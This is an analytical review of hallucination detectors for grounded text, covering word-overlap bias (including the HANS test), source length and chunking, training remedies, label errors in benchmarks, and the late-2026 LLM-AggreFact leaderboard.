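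Word overlap with the source can separate faithful answers from hallucinated ones on average and still misclassify many individual answers. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measured the share of word sequences in each answer that also appeared in its source, for questions about financial documents. The median was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones. But the faithful answers fell into two groups, one that nearly copied the source and a smaller one that paraphrased it loosely. A quarter of faithful answers scored 0.150 or less, while three quarters of hallucinated answers scored at least 0.241. A critic that used a cutoff between those two scores would reject many faithful paraphrases and accept most hallucinations.

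A similar problem affects the single values, such as a date or an account name, that AI agents fill in when they call a tool. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 73% of the supported values appeared in the conversation, but so did 51% of the hallucinated ones, often because the agent had put a real value in the wrong field. Word matching gave an AUROC of 0.670, while the paper's trained critic reached 0.966. A critic can therefore learn much more than word matching when matching words is not enough to classify its training examples.

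### The HANS test

HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built, gave the first clear demonstration that NLI models rely on overlap. It contains 30,000 pairs of sentences, half of them entailed. In every pair, all the words of the response appear in the source. The pairs that aren't entailed are of three kinds:

- The response rearranges the source's words. "The doctors visited the lawyer" becomes "The lawyer visited the doctors".
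- It copies a run of words that isn't a unit of the sentence. "The senator near the lawyer danced" becomes "The lawyer danced".
- It copies a complete clause that the source doesn't assert. "The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept" becomes "The artist slept".

A program made the pairs from templates, using nouns and verbs that are plausible in any combination, so a model can't guess the label from how likely the response sounds, as it could with "The book read the student". A model that treats complete overlap as entailment gets every entailed pair right and every other pair wrong, so it scores 50% overall.

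The four models tested came close to doing that. They labelled almost all the entailed pairs correctly but scored below 10% on most types of non-entailed pair. The best known of them, BERT, was about 84% accurate on MNLI, its training dataset. On HANS, it labelled every pair that differed only by a swapped subject and object as entailed. Its accuracy also varied widely with the type of sentence. For sentences like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it correctly labelled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed 49% of the time, but it always wrongly labelled "The lawyer danced" as entailed.

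The sentences aren't easy for people either, but general difficulty can't explain why the models failed on only one label. Crowdworkers were right 76% of the time and linguists 97%, and the crowdworkers scored about the same on entailed pairs (75%) as on the rest (77%).

### What an encoder can represent

BERT scored zero on swapped subjects and objects, but McCoy and colleagues thought it could probably tell the two apart. The same version of BERT had done well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require finding the subject of a sentence.

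They then retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built from HANS's templates. BERT now did very well on HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The encoder had been able to represent the difference all along, but almost no MNLI examples required it to. By contrast, an older model still failed wherever word order mattered, however many examples it was trained on, because its architecture ignores word order.

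Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, also found that the bias doesn't come from an encoder's original training on ordinary text. Their main finding is that NLI models lean strongly towards "not entailed" when overlap is low, as it can be in paraphrases. HANS can't detect this second bias because all its pairs have complete overlap.

### The same bias in newer critics

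HANS consists of artificial sentences, and its results are from 2019. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) looked for the same bias in five newer critics, using 11 datasets of claims that people had checked against documents. Three are models trained for the task, including an encoder based on RoBERTa-large, and two are prompted language models, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo.

Overlap was measured with ROUGE-2 precision, which is the share of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also appear in the source. The claims for each type of task were then divided into five bands by overlap. All five critics got worse at catching unsupported claims as overlap rose. In the highest band, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers. When overlap was low, they rejected more of the supported claims.

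These results are better evidence than BEGIN's F1 scores, because Godbole and Jia report the share of each class that a critic labels correctly, which doesn't depend on the base rate. Overlap may not be the only cause of the errors, though. An error in a mostly copied sentence is often small, such as one changed number, and a claim in new words may require more inference. Both would be harder to judge even for a critic that ignored overlap. Godbole and Jia acknowledge that the human labels may also be less reliable in these cases.

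Comparing edited versions of the same summary avoids much of this problem. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) used summaries whose errors people had corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had GPT-4 rewrite summaries without changing the facts. A good critic's score should change after a correction and stay the same after a rewrite, but some critics' scores changed more after the rewrites. For most of the critics, adding random sentences from the source to a faulty summary raised the score about as much as fixing the error did, or more, even though the error was still there. A prompted GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the six methods.

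How much rewording changes a critic's scores depends on the kind of rewording. MiniCheck and another trained critic, UniEval, often gave lower scores when a rewrite used a negation to express the same fact, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed". However, *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) applied seven kinds of rewrite and found that these two critics had the most stable scores. Stable scores don't show that a critic is accurate, since a critic that gave every summary the same score would also be stable.

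Tests in 2026 used minimal pairs, in which the faithful and hallucinated versions differ by only a few words. On the medical pairs in *MedFabric*, for example, a fine-tuned DeBERTa did no better than always giving the same answer. Results in *Fact over Fiction*, on English translations of Sinhala sentences, were more encouraging. Reversed subjects and objects were the hardest errors for its two encoders, but mDeBERTa still reached an F1 of 0.804 on them and XLM-RoBERTa 0.752, compared with 0.916 and 0.860 on replaced names. Both encoders had seen reversals in training, so this agrees with the retraining experiment on HANS.

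The same project tested whether its mDeBERTa detector uses the source. The detector flagged 4.5% of faithful translations when given the correct source and all of them when given a different one. With shuffled sources, its AUROC fell from 0.970 to 0.540. These results show that the detector doesn't rely on the translation alone, but it could still be matching words across the two languages, since a different source would have few matching words. The results on reversals are better evidence that it detects errors in who did what.

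### How the bias rewards copying

A critic that gives higher scores to replies sharing words with the source can lead developers to choose dialogue models that just repeat the source. Ghaddar and colleagues trained and tested a model on FaithDial without any of the conversation, so it had no access to what the other speaker had asked. FaithCritic flagged 0.0% of this model's replies, compared with 0.3% for the same model with the full conversation. The replies produced without the conversation were also the most similar to the source of any version tested.

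In the harder half of CHARP, the right reply depends on earlier turns. People judged that 69% of one model's replies there repeated either the whole source, including an irrelevant fact, or only the irrelevant part. FaithCritic flagged 1.9% of that model's replies. Accepting the rest was mostly correct, since a copied irrelevant fact is still faithful to the source, but a developer who looked only at this score would choose a poor dialogue model.

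A bias against paraphrases probably doesn't explain why FaithCritic flagged so many of CHARP's reference replies, because Ghaddar and colleagues say those replies paraphrase the source less than FaithDial's do.

### Longer sources

BEGIN's responses come from three sets of dialogues, whose sources average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat. Responses from Wizard of Wikipedia scored higher on all the automatic measures. In the other two sets, faithful responses scored almost the same as unfaithful ones. A RoBERTa classifier trained on MNLI had an F1 on faithful responses that was 10 points lower on TopicalChat than on Wizard of Wikipedia.

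Source length may not explain all of this. Models trained on TopicalChat produced the largest share of unsupported responses, which alone would lower F1 for the faithful class. If a critic accepted 80% of faithful responses and 20% of the rest, its F1 would fall by nine points when the faithful share fell from 30% to 20%. For measures that compare the response and source symmetrically, longer sources directly cause part of the drop. A 20-word reply copied entirely from a 27-word source has a word-overlap F1 of 0.85, but the same reply copied from a 271-word source has an F1 of 0.14 because it leaves out most of the source.

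A longer source also gives a model more words to combine wrongly. The *Pokémon* reply comes from TopicalChat, where one source can mix facts about several programmes. A 27-word definition of surfing would contain few names to borrow.

TRIVIA+ covers much longer texts. Chen and colleagues report F1 for the hallucinated class at three source lengths. The fine-tuned Mistral is not an encoder.

| Length of source | Fine-tuned Mistral | Prompted Claude | SelfCheckGPT with Claude |
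|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 0.725 | 0.712 | 0.739 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.702 | 0.722 | 0.732 |
| Over 5,000 | 0.504 | 0.621 | 0.508 |

F1 drops mainly above 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. A lower share of hallucinated responses among long sources would also reduce F1, and Chen and colleagues don't report that share at each length. But a lower share alone would reduce F1 by about the same amount for Mistral and Claude, because their error rates are similar. Over the whole test set, Mistral catches 77% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flags about 30% of faithful ones, while Claude catches 82% and wrongly flags 29%. Mistral lost 22 points and Claude only 9, so Mistral must have handled the long sources worse. Length may not be the only reason, because TRIVIA+ draws on several datasets and the long texts may also differ in subject.

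### Splitting a source into chunks

Many encoders can process only about 500 tokens at once, so a critic built on one has to split a long source into chunks and score the claim against each chunk separately. Its final score is the highest of these scores, because one supporting chunk is enough to accept the claim.

Checking a claim against each chunk separately fails when the evidence is spread across several chunks. For example, one chunk of a long biography might give George Harrison's date of birth and another the release date of his first solo album. Neither chunk alone supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, but the two together do.

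Godbole and Jia measured this effect by running the critic Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole sources and on 500-token chunks. They divided one of the 11 datasets into four, so the averages cover 14 sets of claims.

| | Supported claims rejected: whole source / chunks | Unsupported claims accepted: whole source / chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 14 | 16.0% / 20.5% | 30.6% / 27.7% |
| Summaries of meetings | 9.4% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 30.4% |
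| Claims from Wikipedia | 15.7% / 35.7% | 13.7% / 9.8% |

Chunking made the critic stricter. It wrongly rejected far more Wikipedia claims, although its average balanced accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.7% to 75.9%.

To find the claims most at risk, Godbole and Jia calculated each claim's ROUGE-2 precision against the whole source and subtracted the highest value for any chunk. A positive difference means that no single chunk contains all the word pairs that the claim shares with the source. For such claims, chunking changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets. The rate of the opposite change was always below 5%. The calculation takes little compute and needs no labels, but it also relies on shared wording, so it could miss the claim about Harrison's age, which combines two facts without necessarily repeating any word pairs from either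 passage.

### Remedies

Adding hallucinated examples that reuse the source's words (high-overlap negatives) fixes the best-documented error, but it's unclear how far the benefit extends beyond the sentence patterns in those examples. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some HANS patterns out of the additional training data. BERT handled some of the missing patterns well, such as sentences that begin with "certainly" or "probably". But when they left out passive sentences that entail their responses, BERT got every one of them wrong, probably because it had seen many passive sentences that didn't entail theirs and had learned a new shortcut from them. On a separate dataset of comparisons between objects, the additional training helped greatly with short sentences but only modestly with long ones.

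Changing the training method can have similar side effects. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) trained models to reject text with scrambled word order. The models got better at rejecting HANS's false responses, but they also rejected more of the true ones that rearranged the source's words. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) first trained a deliberately biased model, for instance on word overlap alone, and then trained the main model on what the biased one failed to predict. This improved results on HANS's false responses with little loss on the true ones.

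These changes may not help with faithful paraphrases. Rajaee and colleagues found that existing methods for reducing overlap bias, which reportedly worked on tests like HANS, were generally ineffective when overlap was low. There is little direct evidence for the obvious remedy of adding faithful examples that share few words with their sources, because none of the studies discussed here trains the same critic with and without such examples and compares the results by overlap. The closest evidence comes from relabelling Falsesum's data, which raised average AUROC by about five points. The relabelling corrected some paraphrases that had been marked as errors, but it also corrected other labels, so the gain isn't all due to paraphrases.

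A critic that judges each sentence separately, and rejects the response if any sentence fails, can't be misled by copied sentences added at the end. But splitting the response doesn't help with "The actor paid the judge", which is already a single claim, or with evidence spread across chunks of the source. Godbole and Jia cite a finding by MiniCheck's developers that dividing sentences into smaller claims, and rewriting each to make sense on its own, improved results very little.

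Splitting summaries into claims also makes the critic's errors add up. In one set of summaries, people found 19.2% of claims unsupported and 49.0% of summaries faulty. GPT-4-turbo flagged 6.3% of the claims and therefore only 19.2% of the summaries. The RoBERTa version of MiniCheck flagged 31.4% of the claims and therefore 78.8% of the summaries. The two critics have almost the same balanced accuracy (68.5% and 68.8%) on the dataset these summaries come from.

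## Whether the encoder, the data or the labels set the limit

There are three plausible explanations for the errors that trained critics still make, and each leads to a different prediction.

- The encoder is too small. The remaining errors need reasoning that a few hundred million parameters can't perform but a larger model can. A larger model should then do clearly better than an encoder trained on the same examples.
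- The training data is poor. The encoder could learn the distinctions it misses, but too few of its examples require them. The same model should then improve when it gets better examples.
- The test labels are wrong. Critics lose points for correct verdicts. Scores should then rise when people correct the labels, and very different critics should stall at about the same score.

All three can be partly true, and their importance can vary between datasets.

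### Luna and larger models on RAGTruth

Luna is a DeBERTa-large encoder with 440 million parameters, built for chatbots that answer from retrieved documents. Belyi, Friel and colleagues (2024) trained it on about 75,000 answers by GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to questions about finance, medicine, law, customer support and general knowledge. GPT-4-turbo labeled the answers sentence by sentence.

Luna scores every token of a response, which helps with long sources. It splits the source into windows and estimates how likely each window is to support each token. A token's score is its highest across the windows, and the response's score is the lowest across its tokens:

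P(hallucinated) = 1 − min over tokens (max over windows p)

A response can therefore pass if one window supports the claim that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the US and another supports the claim that it was founded in 1791. The method still can't help when a single claim combines facts from two windows, as the claim about George Harrison's age does.

On questions about legal contracts, Luna's performance fell by 13% when the source had 5,000 to 16,000 tokens and by 32% when the source was longer. For a version that judged whole responses, performance fell by 21% and 44% over the same ranges.

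The table compares Luna with larger models on RAGTruth, using F1 for the hallucinated class.

| Critic | Trained on RAGTruth | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 51.3 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | No | 30.8 | 77.4 | 37.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | No | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | Yes | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 |

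Luna's lead over GPT-4-turbo is small, and Belyi and colleagues chose Luna's threshold to give the best overall F1. GPT-4-turbo's published precision and recall on question answering also give an F1 of 48.6, not the reported 45.6. On data-to-text, GPT-4-turbo caught every hallucinated response but flagged nearly all the others too, so its F1 of 78.3 is roughly the score for flagging every response, and Luna did no better.

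Llama-2-13B leads Luna by 13 points, but it was trained on RAGTruth, while Luna was trained only on question answering from other datasets. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training data. Unfamiliar tasks can't explain the whole gap, because it is widest on question answering, the task Luna was trained on. Luna's single threshold may explain part of the gap there, since it gave 80% recall but only 38% precision.

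LettuceDetect, another detector that labels individual tokens, doesn't have this disadvantage because its developers trained it on RAGTruth. Its results on RAGTruth are therefore weaker evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar text.

Yamada and Arase trained an encoder and a larger model on the same RAGTruth data, and without the triplet loss, RoBERTa-base came within two F1 points of Phi-3.5-mini. The Llama-2 detector scores about ten points higher than Phi, possibly because it is larger. But Yamada and Arase used a smaller version of the test set, and detectors like the Llama-2 one also learn to mark the hallucinated words.

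Small differences between models can also be due to chance in training. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained Llama-2 detectors of two sizes on RAGTruth, with five random seeds each. One run at each size failed outright. Across the other four runs at each size, the 13-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 78.8 and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.5 to 13.4 points, so even a four-point gap wasn't reliable.

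### The same 52,000 examples at two sizes

Si and colleagues also trained a larger model, FaithLens, on the same data as FactCG, a DeBERTa encoder with 435 million parameters. They tested both on the multi-step claims of HoVer and on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 datasets in which people checked claims against documents. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) had corrected the labels of the examples they used in *Verifying the Verifiers*.

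| Critic | Parameters | Training examples | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | 75.6 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain fine-tuning | 8 billion | The same 52,000 | 79.1 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 of the 52,000 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Not published | None for this task | 76.1 |
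| GPT-4.1, prompted | Not published | None for this task | 83.0 |

An 18-fold increase in model size raised macro F1 by 0.9 points. Filtering the data and adding explanations then raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score to 82.6. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts and useful explanations raised it further to 86.4. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the full method scored 83.4, well above the score of the larger Llama model with plain fine-tuning.

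Most of the improvement therefore came from training, but it may depend on the type of model. FaithLens writes out its reasoning before its verdict, which an encoder can't do, and it was trained on explanations from a much stronger model. Si and colleagues did not train an encoder on the filtered data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement an encoder could achieve.

Seo and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter critic, ClearCheck, did about equally well at test time whether it wrote out its reasoning first or answered directly. It had learned from examples of both kinds, though, so the written reasoning could still have helped during training.

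### An encoder that beat a prompted model

In the 2025 SciHal competition, entrants labelled claims from a scientific research assistant as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, given the abstracts of the cited articles. In *From RAG to Reality*, Galimzianova, Boriskin and Arshinov (2025) took a DeBERTa-large encoder already trained on NLI and fine-tuned it on the competition's data. It came fourth, with an F1 of 0.58, weighted by label frequency. Qwen3-8B, a language model roughly 20 times as large, scored 0.45.

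But Qwen's prompt contained only two examples of each label, and its reasoning mode was off, while DeBERTa was trained on thousands of examples. The result is a good reason to fine-tune an encoder when labelled data is available. It doesn't show that an encoder would beat Qwen if both were fine-tuned on the same data, and Galimzianova and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuned language models might do better.

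Scores also varied widely between encoders. Two versions of the newer ModernBERT scored 0.56 and 0.57 after the same fine-tuning. SciBERT scored only 0.35 despite being pretrained on scientific text, so familiarity with scientific vocabulary was evidently not enough to score well.

DeBERTa's mistakes on the development data resemble the errors described in earlier sections. It accepted 29 of 89 unverifiable claims as supported. On another occasion, it wrongly accepted a claim that all water sources are probably contaminated with antibiotics, although the cited studies had found contamination only in engineered aquatic environments. Qwen, a larger model, made the same error.

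### Better examples for the same model

Luna also provides a direct test of the data explanation. Belyi and colleagues trained one version on all five subject areas and another on part of the general and medical data. On financial questions, the first version had an AUROC of 0.82 and the second 0.64. These questions involve tables, which the second version had never seen in training. Both versions used the same encoder, so its size had not prevented it from learning to handle tables. However, GPT-4-turbo labelled both the training and test sets, so the scores measure agreement with that model.

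The version trained without legal data did just as well on legal questions, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.78 for the version trained with it. Adding training data from the subject being tested seems to help most when it contains a kind of problem that the other data lacks.

The results of T5 and RoBERTa on BEGIN also fit the data explanation. When the two models were trained on the same data, their macro F1 scores differed by 0.1 to 8.1 points. Changing the training set moved T5's score by up to 20 points and RoBERTa's by up to 18. Noisy test labels can't explain most of the remaining errors, because individual annotators agreed closely with the majority label.

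T5-base and RoBERTa-large score similarly, but model size could still be limiting both, because they are small by current standards. Their scores could also be similar because they learned from the same training sets, or because converting MNLI's labels to BEGIN's lowers both scores. A much larger model trained on the same sets would help to separate these causes.

Seo and colleagues tested whether better data helps with claims that require several facts. They had a language model extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, write a related question and answer it from another article. Repeating this gave chains of facts, which the model turned into claims. They made negative examples by removing some of the supporting articles or changing a detail in the claim.

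The table gives macro F1 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 57,000 ANLI examples, with and without 25,200 of these examples added. Checking HoVer claims requires facts from several articles, and CoverBench includes tables and other complex sources. The last column gives scores for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, with nine examples in the prompt.

| Test data | ANLI only | ANLI and multi-step examples | o1 |
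|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact sample | 80.8 | 81.1 | 85.4 |
| CoverBench | 58.5 | 66.0 | 75.1 |
| HoVer | 75.6 | 81.0 | 85.3 |

The new examples closed a little under half of the gap to o1 on CoverBench and over half on HoVer, but made almost no difference on LLM-AggreFact. The larger training set may account for part of the gain, but more data alone would probably have improved results on all three benchmarks. The remaining gap could be due to differences in model size, reasoning ability or data quality.

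Specialised text gives a similar result. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 53.1 on a set of financial claims, and a version trained on synthetic financial claims had 60.7. Precision and recall both rose, so the change wasn't just a shift in the threshold, but recall was still only 47%.

Training examples can also be too easy. In the SciHal data, a language model and a human expert had agreed at the first attempt on more than half of the training claims. The test set came from claims on which they had not initially agreed. DeBERTa's F1 was 0.75 on held-out training data and 0.58 on the test set. Such claims may be harder to judge, but their labels are also more likely to be debatable.

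### Rechecking the test labels

Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They first removed claims that nobody could check in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims that nearly copied the source. They then sampled 1,749 claims, about half supported and half unsupported.

Four language models judged each claim and gave their reasons. If at least one disagreed with the original label, a language model ran three further checks on whether the dissenting model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 claims, and two people examined each. They found that 117 labels were wrong (6.7% of the sample) and 159 were ambiguous (9.1%). The model had made a mistake in only the remaining 68 cases.

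One ambiguous claim called a football team the Red Devils, while the article called it United. A reader who knows Manchester United's nickname would accept the claim. Other cases involved rounding, such as "1000" for 1000.3, or a full name where the source gave only part of it. The annotators agreed on only 52.4% of cases at first.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying these percentages to the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the data before sampling. They also didn't recheck claims where all four models agreed with the original label, so they would have missed any error that people and models shared.

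In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked two older datasets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, and two people reviewed cases where a model disagreed with the label. When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval.

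Those 15 summaries are 6.4% of QAGS-C, close to the share of wrong labels that Seo and colleagues found. In 34 of the 55 errors in SummEval, the original annotators had missed a hallucination, and in the other 21 they had marked a faithful summary as hallucinated.

The evidence from this second study is weaker than the percentages suggest. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors and used their own definitions of hallucination. They could also see the models' verdicts and reasons, so a persuasive explanation could have swayed them in doubtful cases. If the two still disagreed after discussion, the models' verdicts counted as votes. But the reviewers didn't simply follow the models, since on QAGS-C they accepted only one of the 12 verdicts in which GPT-5 mini disagreed with both Gemini and the original label.

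### How wrong labels limit a score

A perfect critic disagrees with every wrong label and loses a point each time. Suppose a share *e* of the test labels is wrong and a critic's true accuracy is *a*. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term counts cases where the critic and the label are both wrong and therefore match. With 6.7% of labels wrong, a perfect critic would score 93.3%, and a critic that is right 90% of the time would score 84.6%. A true five-point gap between two critics would shrink to 4.3 points. If another 9.1% of claims were ambiguous and the perfect critic matched half of their labels, its score would fall to about 89%.

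Wrong labels can lower the limit on balanced accuracy much more when one class is rare. The test data for AggreFact-CNN, part of LLM-AggreFact, has 501 claims labelled supported and 57 labelled unsupported. If 20 of those 57 labels were wrong, a perfect critic would appear to catch only 37 of the 57 unsupported claims. Its balanced accuracy would be 82%, even though under 4% of all the labels were wrong. The real data may be close to this example. In the sample that Seo and colleagues checked, the number of unsupported claims from this dataset fell from 47 to 21 after they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous cases.

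Correcting the labels changed the ranking of models as well as their scores. These are macro F1 scores without examples in the prompt:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected, ambiguous claims removed | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

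MiniCheck fell from second to fifth of nine models, probably partly because of how the claims were selected. A claim could enter the ambiguous group only if a strong language model had disagreed with its label. Guessing would score around 50 on these claims, so ambiguity alone can't explain o1's score of 9.4. Removing them will help any model that tends to agree with the four used for selection. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but o1 may have more in common with them than MiniCheck does.

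The benefit is nevertheless too large to dismiss, because people confirmed that 117 labels were wrong.

### LLM-AggreFact in late 2026

The full test split of LLM-AggreFact has 29,320 claims. More than half come from RAGTruth, but the leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across all 11 datasets, so each dataset counts equally. Hobbs and Hinson copied the leading scores from the leaderboard on 9 November 2026 and rechecked them on 15 November. Both are founders of the company that sells GauntletScore, and they reported its result themselves.

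| System | Parameters | Average | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Combines three models | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 87.8 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 90.5 |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 | 87.3 |
| Decider v1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 | 89.0 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not published | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| d1-ultra | Not published | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 89.2 |
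| nimble-v4 | 9 billion | 77.8 | 67.8 | 60.1 | 88.9 |

The order of the top systems means little because the 95% interval for GauntletScore, 78.5 to 80.5, includes the averages of the next four. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev separately on all 29,320 claims and found 78.6% (interval 77.6% to 79.6%), which agrees with the leaderboard's figure. The test labels are public, so Hobbs and Hinson could not rule out that some models had been trained on them.

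All the single models in the table are decision models, a type that several companies released in 2026. A decision model chooses from a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each, instead of writing text. Its output is like an encoder critic's, but it can answer new questions without further training. The leading decision models with published sizes are 20 to 60 times as large as FactCG.

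*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general language model, on 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth. Perplexity's Decider and gpt-6-sol both had a balanced accuracy of 82.7%, but Decider missed more hallucinations and gpt-6-sol raised more false alarms. Decider missed 31.5% of hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of those without hallucinations, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Decider took 0.34 seconds per response and cost 9 cents for the whole set, while gpt-6-sol took 2 seconds per response and cost about $11.

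Clef, another decision model, did worse. Its balanced accuracy was only 68.2% on these responses, although it scores 87.3% on RAGTruth's single claims in LLM-AggreFact. A developer who checks whole responses therefore can't rely on the leaderboard to choose a model.

These prices also weaken the old argument that encoders are cheaper to run. Belyi and colleagues estimated that Luna, which could check 16,000 tokens in under a second, cost 97% less to run than a critic based on GPT-3.5. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* similarly put the cost of checking the benchmark at up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model run locally. A small encoder can still keep private documents on a company's own hardware, but its cost advantage over the cheapest hosted models is now much smaller.

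### The best encoder's place

FactCG's DeBERTa version can average at most 77.8%, because it is not among the six published systems with the highest averages. Its average is probably around 75%, since it trails MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version by 2.5 points on the corrected data, and that version averages 77.4% on the leaderboard. Bespoke Labs, which developed that MiniCheck model, reports 71.8% for HHEM 2.1, a version of the critic behind Vectara's hallucination rates. If the estimate for FactCG is right, the best encoder is within about five points of models many times its size.

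On AggreFact-CNN, FactCG scores 70.1%, higher than every decision model in the table. Each unsupported claim there accounts for almost 0.9 points, so its lead over the best of them is about three claims. GauntletScore's larger lead seems to come partly from checking summaries one sentence at a time. It correctly judged 15 claims that one of its component models got wrong when used alone, and in eight of them this method isolated a single false detail. A critic of any size could use the same method.

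ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by specialists, provides the clearest evidence that the labels set the limit. The seven systems in the table differ greatly in size and design, but all score between 59.0% and 60.6% on it, where guessing would score 50%. In the sample that Seo and colleagues rechecked, corrections and removals cut the number of ExpertQA claims labelled unsupported from 50 to 29. On that corrected sample, FactCG has a macro F1 of 75.3 and FaithLens 79.6. The sample is small and the table uses a different measure, but a jump this large suggests that many of ExpertQA's original labels are wrong or debatable.

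Labels can't be the main limit on every benchmark. On REVEAL, which tests steps in reasoning chains, the same systems score between 88.6% and 91.6%, so its labels must be fairly consistent. Results on HoVer and CoverBench also remain uneven after correction, and the multi-step training examples made a clear difference on both.
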